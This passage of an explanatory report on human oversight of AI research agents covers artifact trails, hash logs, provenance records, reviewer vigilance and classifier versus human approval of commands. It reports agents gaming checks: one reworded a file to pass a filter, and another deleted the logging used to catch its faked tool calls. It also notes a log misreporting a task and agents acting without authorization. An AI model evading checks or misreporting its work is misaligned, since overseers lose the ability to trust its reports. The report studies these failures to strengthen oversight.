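Lin and Yeh largely accept this. They describe their checkpoints as a way to build trust on new questions, which have no earlier review for comparison. They say it is unproven whether human oversight makes the pipeline more or less accurate. They were preparing a validation study that would reproduce published Cochrane reviews.

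The other papers don't settle the question. Moreno and colleagues leave tests of different versions of JFC to future work, and Gao and Xiao ran each paper only once. Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested NORA with individual components removed and concluded that its specialised design helps, but their main results don't isolate the effect of the human checkpoints. The closest comparison may be Collider-Bench, a test cited by Moreno and colleagues in which agents reproduce published particle-physics searches. No agent reliably beat a baseline that involved a physicist. This is evidence for expert help in general, but it doesn't show whether one approval at a fixed point would provide that help.

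A proper test of checkpoints would need about 320 runs with them and 320 without, all on problems with known answers. That would give an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, a drop in wrong reports from 8% to 3%, the effect of adding two checkpoints in the previous section's example. JFC's results come from six analyses and NORA's from three. The finance pipeline has completed 324 runs, enough for one of the two groups.

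## What must a pipeline record, and can people find errors in the record?

A reviewer at the case checkpoint can compare the liver reports only if the pipeline has saved them. The team also needs a record to explain failures. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts their causes into three groups: the system itself, such as what a model learned in training; the context, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page; and the agent's reasoning, such as a misunderstood request. Any of these could produce a bad comparison group and the same ratio of 1.5. The paper lists three kinds of evidence that help tell them apart: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Existing incident reports rely mostly on public data, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning text or browser history.

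### What to save

For the Monday analysis, a complete artifact trail would hold the following:

| What the pipeline saves | In the Monday analysis | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Input data, with a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each file | The downloaded reports themselves, since the same query may return different ones next month | Confirm that a rerun starts from the same reports |
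| Code and environment | Every script, and the version of every software library | Repeat the calculation and read the rule that removed duplicates |
| Exact model version and settings | The dated version name, since "latest" may mean a different model next week | See whether a changed result followed a change of model |
| Prompts | The plan, and everything the model read before each decision | Find out whether a bad choice came from the instructions |
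| Tool calls and raw outputs | Each command with its arguments, result and time | Check that a step took place and what it returned |
| Failed attempts | Crashed fits, empty searches, and comparison groups that the agent tried and dropped | Spot a result that the agent picked from several |
| Review verdicts | Each machine reviewer's objections, and the version it reviewed | See how the agent answered each objection |
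| Human decisions | Name, time, files opened, decision and reason | Ask the person who approved the comparison group why they did |

The raw reports contain patients' details, so the trail needs the same protection as the database they came from. How long a team must keep the trail is partly a legal question, which a later section covers.

Failed attempts are the easiest thing to leave out of a record, because nothing in the final report depends on them. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Fang Zhou, 2026) gives an example that shows why they are worth recording. It describes auto_research, a pipeline for analysing X-ray data from a NASA satellite, whose agents write new analysis tools with tests for each. In one session, the lead agent told the coding agent that "a test never generates data". The lead later wrote a test that broke this rule, using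 two small tables of hand-picked values, and told the coding agent to add it. An automatic check rejected the file because it contained the word "synthetic". The coding agent reworded the text, the check passed, and a machine reviewer approved the tests with the made-up tables still in them.

The tables did little harm, since they were only used to test whether the tool could tell a changing signal from a steady one. But someone who opened only the finished file would see passing tests. They wouldn't know that a check had rejected an earlier version, which the run log records, or that the coder had got past the check by changing a word.

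### Hashes and append-only logs

A record is of little use in a dispute if somebody could have edited it. To make edits detectable, a log can include each file's hash, a short code that a program computes from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. SHA-256 is designed to make it practically impossible to find two files with the same hash, so if a file's hash still matches the one in the log, the file hasn't changed.

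The log needs protection too. In an append-only log, software can add entries but can't change or delete old ones. One way to detect tampering is to compute each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash together:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, entryₖ)

If somebody alters entry 40 of 200, its hash and every later hash change. An administrator with full access could recompute all 161 hashes and hide the change. To prevent this, the team can send the latest hash each week to a system the administrator doesn't control.

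A hash can also identify exactly what a person approved. If the pharmacologist's approval includes the hash of the list of comparison drugs, the pipeline can refuse to fit the model with any other list. In JFC's Higgs analysis, the agent changed its method after the person had approved the work. If the approval had included the hash of the fitting script, the software could have stopped the run and requested approval again.

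None of this makes the contents correct. The file with 20 extra liver reports has a valid hash, and a chain of hashes can't reveal an event the software never logged.

### The record behind one number

Files and logs are easier to search if the pipeline also saves the connections between them. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published PROV, a standard for recording these connections. PROV has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file. An activity is something that happens over a period, such as running a script. An agent is a person or thing responsible for an activity, so a pharmacologist and a language model both count as agents.

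Named relations connect them. For example, `used(fit-run, cases_coded.csv)` means that the model fit read the classified cases, and `wasGeneratedBy(ratio.json, fit-run)` means that it produced the file containing the ratio. Here is what such a record might contain for the false alarm, where the agent reported a ratio of 3.0 because it had counted 10 patients as 30:

| Output | Activity that produced it | What the activity used | Who was responsible |
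|---|---|---|---|
| "3.0" in the draft report | Write the report, 09:52 | ratio.json | AI agent |
| ratio.json | Run fit.py, 09:34 | cases_coded.csv, comparison.csv | AI agent |
| comparison.csv | Choose the drugs, 02:41 | Known side effects of the candidate drugs | AI agent; a pharmacologist approved the list at 09:31 |
| cases_coded.csv | Classify the reports, 02:30 | cases_unique.csv, prompt, model version | AI agent; a reviewer approved the cases at 09:14 after opening only the summary |
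| cases_unique.csv | Run dedupe.py, 02:12 | cases_clean.csv | AI agent |
| cases_clean.csv | Run clean.py, 02:07 | reports_raw.csv | AI agent |
| reports_raw.csv | Download the reports, 02:00 | Sunday's release of the database | AI agent |

Someone who doubts the 3.0 can follow the links back to cases_unique.csv and open the script that made it. The script contains the faulty duplicate rule, and the 30 liver reports are available to compare. The 09:14 entry also shows why the case checkpoint didn't help.

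The team can also follow the links in the other direction. Once it knows the rule is faulty, it can search for every result that depended on dedupe.py. If the agent has used that script on twelve Mondays, the search returns twelve reports that need correcting.

PROV has no specific terms for a prompt, a call to a language model or the model's response. PROV-AGENT, an extension that Renan Souza and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds them. It treats a model call as an activity that uses a prompt and generates a response, which later activities may use. With these records, a reviewer could trace a bad comparison group to the exact prompt given to the model that selected it.

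### What the agent said and what the system recorded

An artifact trail mixes two kinds of text that can look alike. The agent writes some of it, including its summaries, reasons and statements that a step is finished. The software around the agent records the rest, such as the command that ran, the time and the result.

An agent's log can differ from what the agent actually did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a participant asked an agent to order a pizza and then added garlic puffs and fries. The log recorded that the agent had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

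An agent that can change the recording software is a bigger problem. Zhou recounts an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on a coding agent that could rewrite its own code. The researchers wanted to reduce how often its model faked tool calls. The agent's code logged a marker at every real call, the model copied that marker into its text when it faked one, and a script counted the copies. The agent removed the logging, then got a perfect score while still faking calls. In auto_research, the operating system blocks the agents' access to the code that runs the checks, so they can't do the same.

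Even a log that the agent can't edit may contain a false result. Suppose the agent runs a one-line script that prints "ratio = 3.0" without calculating anything. The logging software will correctly record that the command ran and printed that text. To rule this out, the pipeline has to restrict which outputs count as results.

### A rule for reported numbers

In auto_research, most agents can finish a task only by submitting a report, and a program called the validator checks it first. It accepts a number only if one of these is true:

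- The number appears in the recorded output of an approved tool, and the report cites that output.
- The number appears in the person's original request, and the report cites the request.
- The report gives the number's location in a published paper that it cites.

An approved tool is one that a person wrote, or one that has passed automatic checks and a review by a model from a different company. (A later section describes how well those checks caught planted defects.) Output from other commands doesn't count, so the validator would reject the number that the one-line script above prints in a command window. Numbers that the agent read in a file or on a web page don't count either. The validator also excludes output from failed calls and from runs on synthetic data, along with anything computed from that output. If it rejects a report, it sends the report back to the agent with the reasons.

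Zhou asked the pipeline six times to reproduce 14 published measurements of Cygnus X-1, a black hole with a companion star. Three runs used the normal models and three used weaker models in the main roles. Two runs reported all 14 quantities. The other four had no working tool for some quantities and reported those as not measured. This is better than the invented sensor readings described earlier, but the comparison is rough because the tasks differed and auto_research's agents are told that reporting a failure carries no penalty.

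In one of those runs, the lead agent, rather than the validator, kept out two of the missing values. Another agent had calculated them with ordinary commands and included them in its report to the lead, which left them out because the calculation hadn't subtracted the background.

The rule establishes where a number came from, but not whether the method was right. The faulty 3.0 would pass, because an approved tool calculated it and ratio.json contains it. Zhou reports similar cases. When the pipeline compared 24 observations of black-hole systems, it found a correlation of 0.947 between how polarized the X-rays were and how many of them were high-energy. But gas absorbs much of the low-energy radiation from one of the sources, which makes its two observations look more energetic than they are. Those two contributed to the correlation, and the pipeline didn't detect the problem. In another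 case, a person noticed that a trusted, human-written script was dropping all the data from one of the satellite's three detectors.

A number can also come from the wrong place in the right file. The output with the ratio of 3.0 includes its confidence interval, 2.1 to 4.4, so a report that gave the ratio as 2.1 would pass. The rule is weaker for long outputs. If an output holds 500 two-digit numbers spread evenly between 10 and 99, an invented two-digit number has a better than 99% chance of matching one of them. With four-digit numbers, the chance is about 5%. A stricter rule could require the agent to name the field as well as the file.

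Numbers from published papers get the least checking. The validator requires a location for each number but doesn't compare the number with the text there, because software often garbles the text of PDF files.

### When every statement has a source

The rule also covers only numbers, but much of a report is words. A sentence such as "The association held up under every check" could mislead a doctor as badly as a wrong ratio.

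Kosmos, a 2025 AI system for scientific discovery, links every statement in its reports to the analysis notebook or paper it came from. Independent scientists examined 102 of these statements and judged 79.4% accurate, according to Zhou. They judged the other 21 inaccurate, even though each had a source. At that rate, a report with 25 statements would contain about five errors.

In the Kosmos team's own breakdown, about 86% of the statements based on data analysis were accurate, as were 82% of those based on published papers. Statements that combined evidence into an interpretation were the least accurate, at 58%, though there were only 19 of them. This makes sense, because a link that leads a reader to the ratio of 3.0 can't confirm that the medicine is harming livers.

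These figures don't measure whether the links helped, because the scientists had no version without links for comparison. A reader who knows which notebook to open can probably check a statement much faster than one who has to find it, but someone still has to do the checking.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

If the team runs the saved scripts on the saved data with the same software, it should get 3.0 again. If it asks the agent to repeat the whole analysis, the agent may choose different comparison drugs and get a different number, even if the artifact trail is complete.

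One reason is that a language model usually picks each next word at random from a weighted list of candidates. A team can often turn this randomness off, but small numerical differences remain. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's servers may group requests differently when they are busy, which can change that order. If two candidate words are almost tied, a difference this small can change which one is picked, and everything the model writes afterwards may change too.

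The other reason is that suppliers retire old models. A team that uses a model over the internet can't keep a copy, so after a few years the exact version in the record may no longer be available. If the team saves the model's responses, the software can replay the run using those instead of calling the model again. A replay reproduces what happened, but it doesn't show whether the model would make the same choices again. Teams that use open-weight models, which anyone can download, can save the model itself.

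Zhou's three runs with the normal models varied, even though they had the same request, tools and data. They recovered 8, 14 and 14 of the 14 quantities, took between 3.5 and 21.5 hours, and cost between $38 and $121. In the run that recovered eight, the machine reviewer had rejected all five versions of a new tool, so the pipeline continued without it. The two complete runs agreed closely on the values of the 12 quantities that most of the runs recovered. Zhou acknowledges that three runs are too few to measure consistency.

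Agreement between runs doesn't prove accuracy either. In all six runs, every measured degree of X-ray polarization was below the published value. A related pipeline traced this to how the analysis weighted the data. Repeating the run a hundred times with the same weighting would probably give the same low values.

### Do people find errors by reading the record?

Of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, 72% contained evidence of the error before the run failed. But a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each of the 200 actions in the log of one Monday run would need 100 minutes to read it, more than twice as long as the three checkpoints take together. At a far larger scale, OpenAI had to search roughly 50 petabytes of data in 2026 to learn what its agents had done without authorization, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

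Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people find errors in an agent's record. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Microsoft's Magentic-UI, browses the web to carry out tasks. Its normal display shows the plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

In the first study, people supervised three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching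 at that moment.

The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written explanation with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognized that it was wrong in 9 of 23 cases with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the written explanation and 15 of 23 with the checklist. People took longest with the checklist, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. Each summary was used with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

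People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart of the Monday analysis would also look reasonable. It would show the agent fetching data, cleaning it and removing duplicates in a sensible order, but it wouldn't show the faulty rule the agent used to remove duplicates.

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record, with links from each item to the relevant action or screenshot. Twelve new people used both this display and the normal one. Half of the answers they judged were wrong. The counts below follow from the percentages and averages in the paper:

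| | Normal display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

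People were somewhat faster with the new display, particularly when they caught an error, and more confident overall. But they did not catch more errors. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 73% to 77%, only because they accepted two more correct answers.

The confidence scores may matter most to a team designing a checkpoint. With the normal display, reviewers who had missed an error tended to be unsure, so a team could have asked for a second opinion whenever confidence was low. With the new display, they were as confident as reviewers who had accepted a correct answer, so low confidence no longer signalled a missed error. Reviewers missed only 11 errors with each display, so the change could be partly due to chance. The uncertainty ranges for time and accuracy also include no effect.

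Participants could use the web, and many did the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. A reviewer on the drug-safety team couldn't redo the analysis in five minutes, so the catch rate for work like theirs may be below 54%.

Participants often checked whatever was easiest, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. A reviewer who does this will confirm that 3% divided by 1% is 3 and feel reassured, even if the percentages themselves are wrong.

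The researchers suspect that the checklist's green check marks made people overconfident. They had prepared the marks by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, it still got a green mark. On the Monday checklist, "duplicates removed" would get a green mark because the agent had written those words. It would be safer to leave the item unmarked until a script or a person has compared the reports.

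Participants also wanted to see what the agent had looked for and failed to find, and which other options it could have chosen. A pipeline can show this only if it has saved the searches that found nothing and the options the agent rejected.

### Directing readers to doubtful outputs

When there is too much to read, software can help people choose where to start. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents a set of charts for overseeing FARS, an AI system that writes research papers. FARS ran for more than 417 hours and produced over 166 papers, or about one every two and a half hours. The charts cover the first 103. They group the papers by topic, compare their scores from an automated reviewing service, and show which criticisms tend to occur together. A researcher can use the charts to pick out unusual or borderline papers to read in full.

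About three-quarters of the papers scored between 5 and 6, in a range labelled acceptable. Pal and Mueller suggest spending more reading time on borderline papers than on the rest. They also found that weak comparisons with existing methods and insufficient statistical testing were more common in papers scoring below 5, so a reader can look for those faults first.

However, the automated reviewer produces both the scores and the criticisms. If it misses an error, as it is likely to do when the defect is silent, the paper gets a good score and nobody looking at the charts has a reason to open it. A team can therefore also read some high-scoring papers chosen at random. If one in ten high-scoring papers contains a serious error, a random sample of 20 will include at least one such paper about 88% of the time, although the reader still has to notice the error.

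## Why do reviewers stop catching errors?

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how well people spot an agent's mistakes. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers. The pharmacologist who approves the list of comparison drugs each Monday has a harder task because bad lists are rarer. If the agent chooses a bad list in 2% of runs, the pharmacologist will see about one a year, among 51 good ones.

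Psychologists have found several reasons why a reviewer might miss an error. Attention can fade within half an hour. People check a system less when it has been reliable, and they are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. Over years, a reviewer may also lose the skill to tell good output from bad.

### Fading attention on a long watch

During the Second World War, British aircrews searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching radar screens for small blips. The observers were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he reproduced the problem with a simulated radar display. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then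 more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, concluded that nobody can watch for unlikely faults for long, so an automatic alarm has to do it. Plant managers often made operators fill in a log to keep them attentive, but she pointed out that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A reviewer can likewise tick off a checklist without noticing what is in the work being checked.

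Checkpoints avoid much of this problem because the material under review, such as a list of drugs, stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, whereas a radar blip disappears. Permission prompts are more like a radar watch because they are a long series of similar events, nearly all harmless. In the laboratory, people detect fewer signals when the harmless events come faster.

### Looking less at what has been reliable

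Long watches aren't the only reason reviewers miss errors. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch.

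For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed the same, at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant-reliability group were detecting far fewer of the routine's failures than those in the changing-reliability group. When participants had nothing to do except monitor the system, they caught failures very efficiently in both conditions.

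So the participants could see the failures, but they turned their attention to steering and fuel once the routine seemed predictable. A reviewer who opens a checkpoint between two meetings is in a similar position. But the experiment lasted only two hours, so it doesn't show how trust builds over forty weekly reviews. The closest evidence on AI comes from interviews. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 12 regular users about times they had accepted AI output without checking it carefully. One described examining the work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

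Automation complacency and automation bias can lead to the same wrong approval, but the reviewer behaves differently in each case. Suppose the list contains three drugs known to harm the liver. A complacent reviewer approves it without looking closely. A reviewer with automation bias sees the three drugs, reads the agent's assurance that the list is balanced, and approves it anyway. Persuading reviewers to open the file would help with complacency but would do little about automation bias, because a reviewer with that bias has already opened it.

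Researchers divide the errors from automation bias into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when a reviewer doesn't look for duplicate reports because the agent flagged none. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong recommendation, such as one to merge two reports that describe different patients.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention plays a central part in each. Experts were susceptible as well as beginners. Simple practice didn't cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals.

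### Missing errors because they are rare

Reviewers can miss an error even if they are fresh and have no automation to rely on. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets people missed was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether expert radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer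 cases*. The images were identical, so their difficulty can't explain the gap. But the radiologists may have tried harder in the later session because it was plainly a test.

This differs from the radar problem because a mammogram, like a list of drugs, stays in view until the reader moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. One explanation, based on research summarised in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, is that people who rarely find anything inspect less of the image before deciding that it is clear. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses at 10% to wandering attention.

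A third possibility is that the reviewer looks just as carefully but needs more evidence before objecting. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of such decisions, separates a person's ability to tell good from bad from the amount of evidence they require. If p is the share of lists that are bad, the threshold that costs least overall is to reject a list when

P(evidence if bad) ÷ P(evidence if good) > [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

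Suppose that half of all lists are bad and both kinds of mistake are equally serious. The right-hand side is then 1, so the pharmacologist should reject any list that looks more likely to be bad than good. Say this catches 84% of bad lists and wrongly stops 16% of good ones. If only 2% of lists are bad, the right-hand side rises to 49. In the standard model, where the evidence for good and bad lists forms two overlapping bell curves, the same pharmacologist would now catch only 17% of bad lists and wrongly stop about 0.2% of good ones. In 100 lists, that means about two wrong decisions instead of the 16 under the earlier rule, but five out of six bad lists get through.

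People's behaviour often shifts in the direction this calculation suggests, even though they don't work it out explicitly. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people often detect fewer signals during a long watch because they start to require more evidence, not because they see less well. One suggested reason is that they learn how rare the signals are.

Reviewers may also miss a particular kind of error because it is rare, even if they often catch other kinds. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may have been harder to recognise. Still, a case reviewer who finds a misspelled drug name every week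 won't necessarily notice a patient counted three times.

Most of these studies involve searching pictures, while judging whether drugs make a fair comparison is mostly reasoning. The arithmetic of the threshold applies to both tasks, but the size of the effect on an analysis is unknown.

### Losing the skill to judge

Bainbridge's larger point was that automation weakens skills operators still need. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to deal with unusual situations after months of having little to do. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and so does knowledge, because people recall more easily what they use often. Classroom teaching is a poor replacement for practice, since people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.

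Today's pharmacologist may have spent ten years choosing comparison groups by hand and learning which ones gave misleading ratios. A successor who joins after the agent takes over will have approved hundreds of lists of comparison groups without ever making one. Bainbridge foresaw the same problem in 1983, when former manual operators were supervising automated plants with skills that later generations couldn't be expected to have.

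Reviewers also need to know the current state of the pipeline. Bainbridge observed that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A reviewer who opens a checkpoint hours after the run started lacks that feel and has little time to acquire it in a 15-minute review. The automation can make matters worse by compensating for a fault until it is too large to control, which hides the early signs, much as an agent does when it works around a renamed column.

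If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, it isn't clear whose decision should stand when the two disagree, and practice can't solve that problem. Bainbridge called human monitoring in this situation "an impossible task". The drug-safety team isn't quite in that position, since a pharmacologist can still recognise a drug that harms the liver. The team would be closer to it if, at step 6, the agent fitted a statistical model that nobody on the team could have built.

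*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, claiming that people find it harder to intervene reliably as the system becomes more capable. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees, who generated all their code with AI, felt that their own coding skills were "getting rusty". That is one person's impression, and Bainbridge's paper is mainly an argument drawn from industrial plants. Neither gives a rate at which reviewers lose the ability to judge an analysis.

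### Is it wrong to check a reliable system less?

Checking takes time, and people who have approved forty good lists have some reason to expect another. A check is worth its cost when

p × c × L > t

where p is the chance of an error, c the chance that the reviewer catches it, L the loss if nobody does, and t the cost of checking. With a 2% chance of a bad list, an 80% catch rate and a 15-minute review, the check pays only if a missed error would cost more than about 16 hours of work. For a wrong chart label, skipping the check would be sensible. Several of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants described reasoning this way, and said they checked more when the stakes were higher.

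Some researchers object to the word "complacency". Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that it blames the operator for missing a signal when complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation safety consultancy, quotes this passage and describes a near miss on a British railway in 2015. A team of track workers had walked back from their work site without incident while trains were still running, so after lunch they assumed they could safely do it again. Everyone on the team agreed that complacency was a factor, but the word adds little to this explanation.

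In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued that "complacency" replaces one label with another instead of breaking the behaviour into things researchers can measure. They also argued that no evidence could prove the concept wrong, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant for. The explanation can become circular, with complacency given as the reason an operator missed a fault and the missed fault given as the evidence of complacency. In *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), Dekker made a similar complaint about Parasuraman and Manzey's model.

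The 1993 experiment largely avoids the charge of circularity. Parasuraman and colleagues changed how the automation behaved and counted the failures that people detected, so they didn't have to infer a state of mind. "Complacency" can be a name for the measured difference in detection. The counts alone don't show whether people were checking less than they should have.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, which counts against the idea that looking less at reliable automation was rational there. People with constant, highly reliable automation did divide their attention less efficiently, but they improved over time, when growing complacency should have made them worse.

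The case for checking a pipeline less has two weaknesses. First, silent defects make it hard to know how reliable the agent is. Second, the pharmacologist saves 15 minutes, while patients bear the risk of a missed liver injury. If the threshold formula treats a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for rare errors returns to where it was when half of the lists were bad.

Moray and Inagaki are probably right about blame. If sensible people predictably stop checking under certain conditions, telling them to be more careful is unlikely to help much, and the 2010 review found the same. But the errors still reach the report, whether or not anyone was at fault.

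### The dangerous command that most testers approved

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test of people supervising an AI agent's commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

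Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's classifier, the automated check that has replaced most permission prompts in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The full breakdown follows from the counts that Anthropic gives:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column covers the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. Testers rejected six of them, or 5%. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

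Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like the decline in Mackworth's experiments, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing was random. Fatigue during the session can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, since about five out of six did so even when the command came early. They may already have had a habit of clicking "approve", or cared little about a project that wasn't theirs.

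Anthropic's usage data suggest that the habit is common. The settings people choose are better evidence of this than the 97% approval rate for permission prompts, which could be high because most commands are harmless. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that amount to nearly the same thing. The share of users with such rules was rising by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

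These users stopped checking by choice rather than through inattention, much as the rationality objection would predict. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that people have chosen to keep seeing.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those using the classifier. Because the sample contained only flagged sessions, these rates don't apply to ordinary use. Users also chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

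All of this comes from a company testing its own product, which it was about to make the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment, not on their own projects, where a deleted folder would have affected them. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers rejected safe commands, so we can't tell whether they failed to see the danger or were reluctant to object. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a worse result for the classifier, which missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The post says that the classifier doesn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. The 13.6% figure, however, measures how people actually review prompts, and most of that review was not careful.

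Most importantly for an analysis, the testers were judging commands. Approving a plan is closer to the decision a reviewer makes at a checkpoint, but the 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't measure how often users catch faulty ones. Users may reject a sound plan because they want something different, and nobody planted faulty plans to see how many would be approved.

### When the checks pass but the work is wrong

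Dissanayake and colleagues' study resembled a checkpoint more closely, because participants had to decide whether finished work was right. After the interviews, the researchers ran an experiment in which 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a visible failure: automatic checks failed and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect that the checks didn't detect.

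Participants had to get the code to pass the checks before handing it over. They were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

They readily identified the visible failures, which isn't surprising when the software blocks the work and explains why. They found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. (The researchers had no usable outcome for one task.)

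Most participants did try to check. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the required checks. What they did often couldn't have revealed the defect, as this breakdown of the 43 failures shows:

| How far the participant got | Silent defects left in the code |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
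| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a member's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal the error. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. To choose that test, a participant had to consider that the code might mishandle refunds.

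Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the silent defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures (79%). In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they didn't. Participants then saw how their code had done, but confidence in the second round was still almost as high after a failure, at 3.94.

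Time spent on the task was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes when people found the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. When they found it, they also spent more of that time without typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect, so requiring everyone to spend ten minutes wouldn't necessarily raise the catch rate.

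Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results fit Bainbridge's concern, since the ability to judge the work seems to come from knowing how to do it rather than from having supervised an agent.

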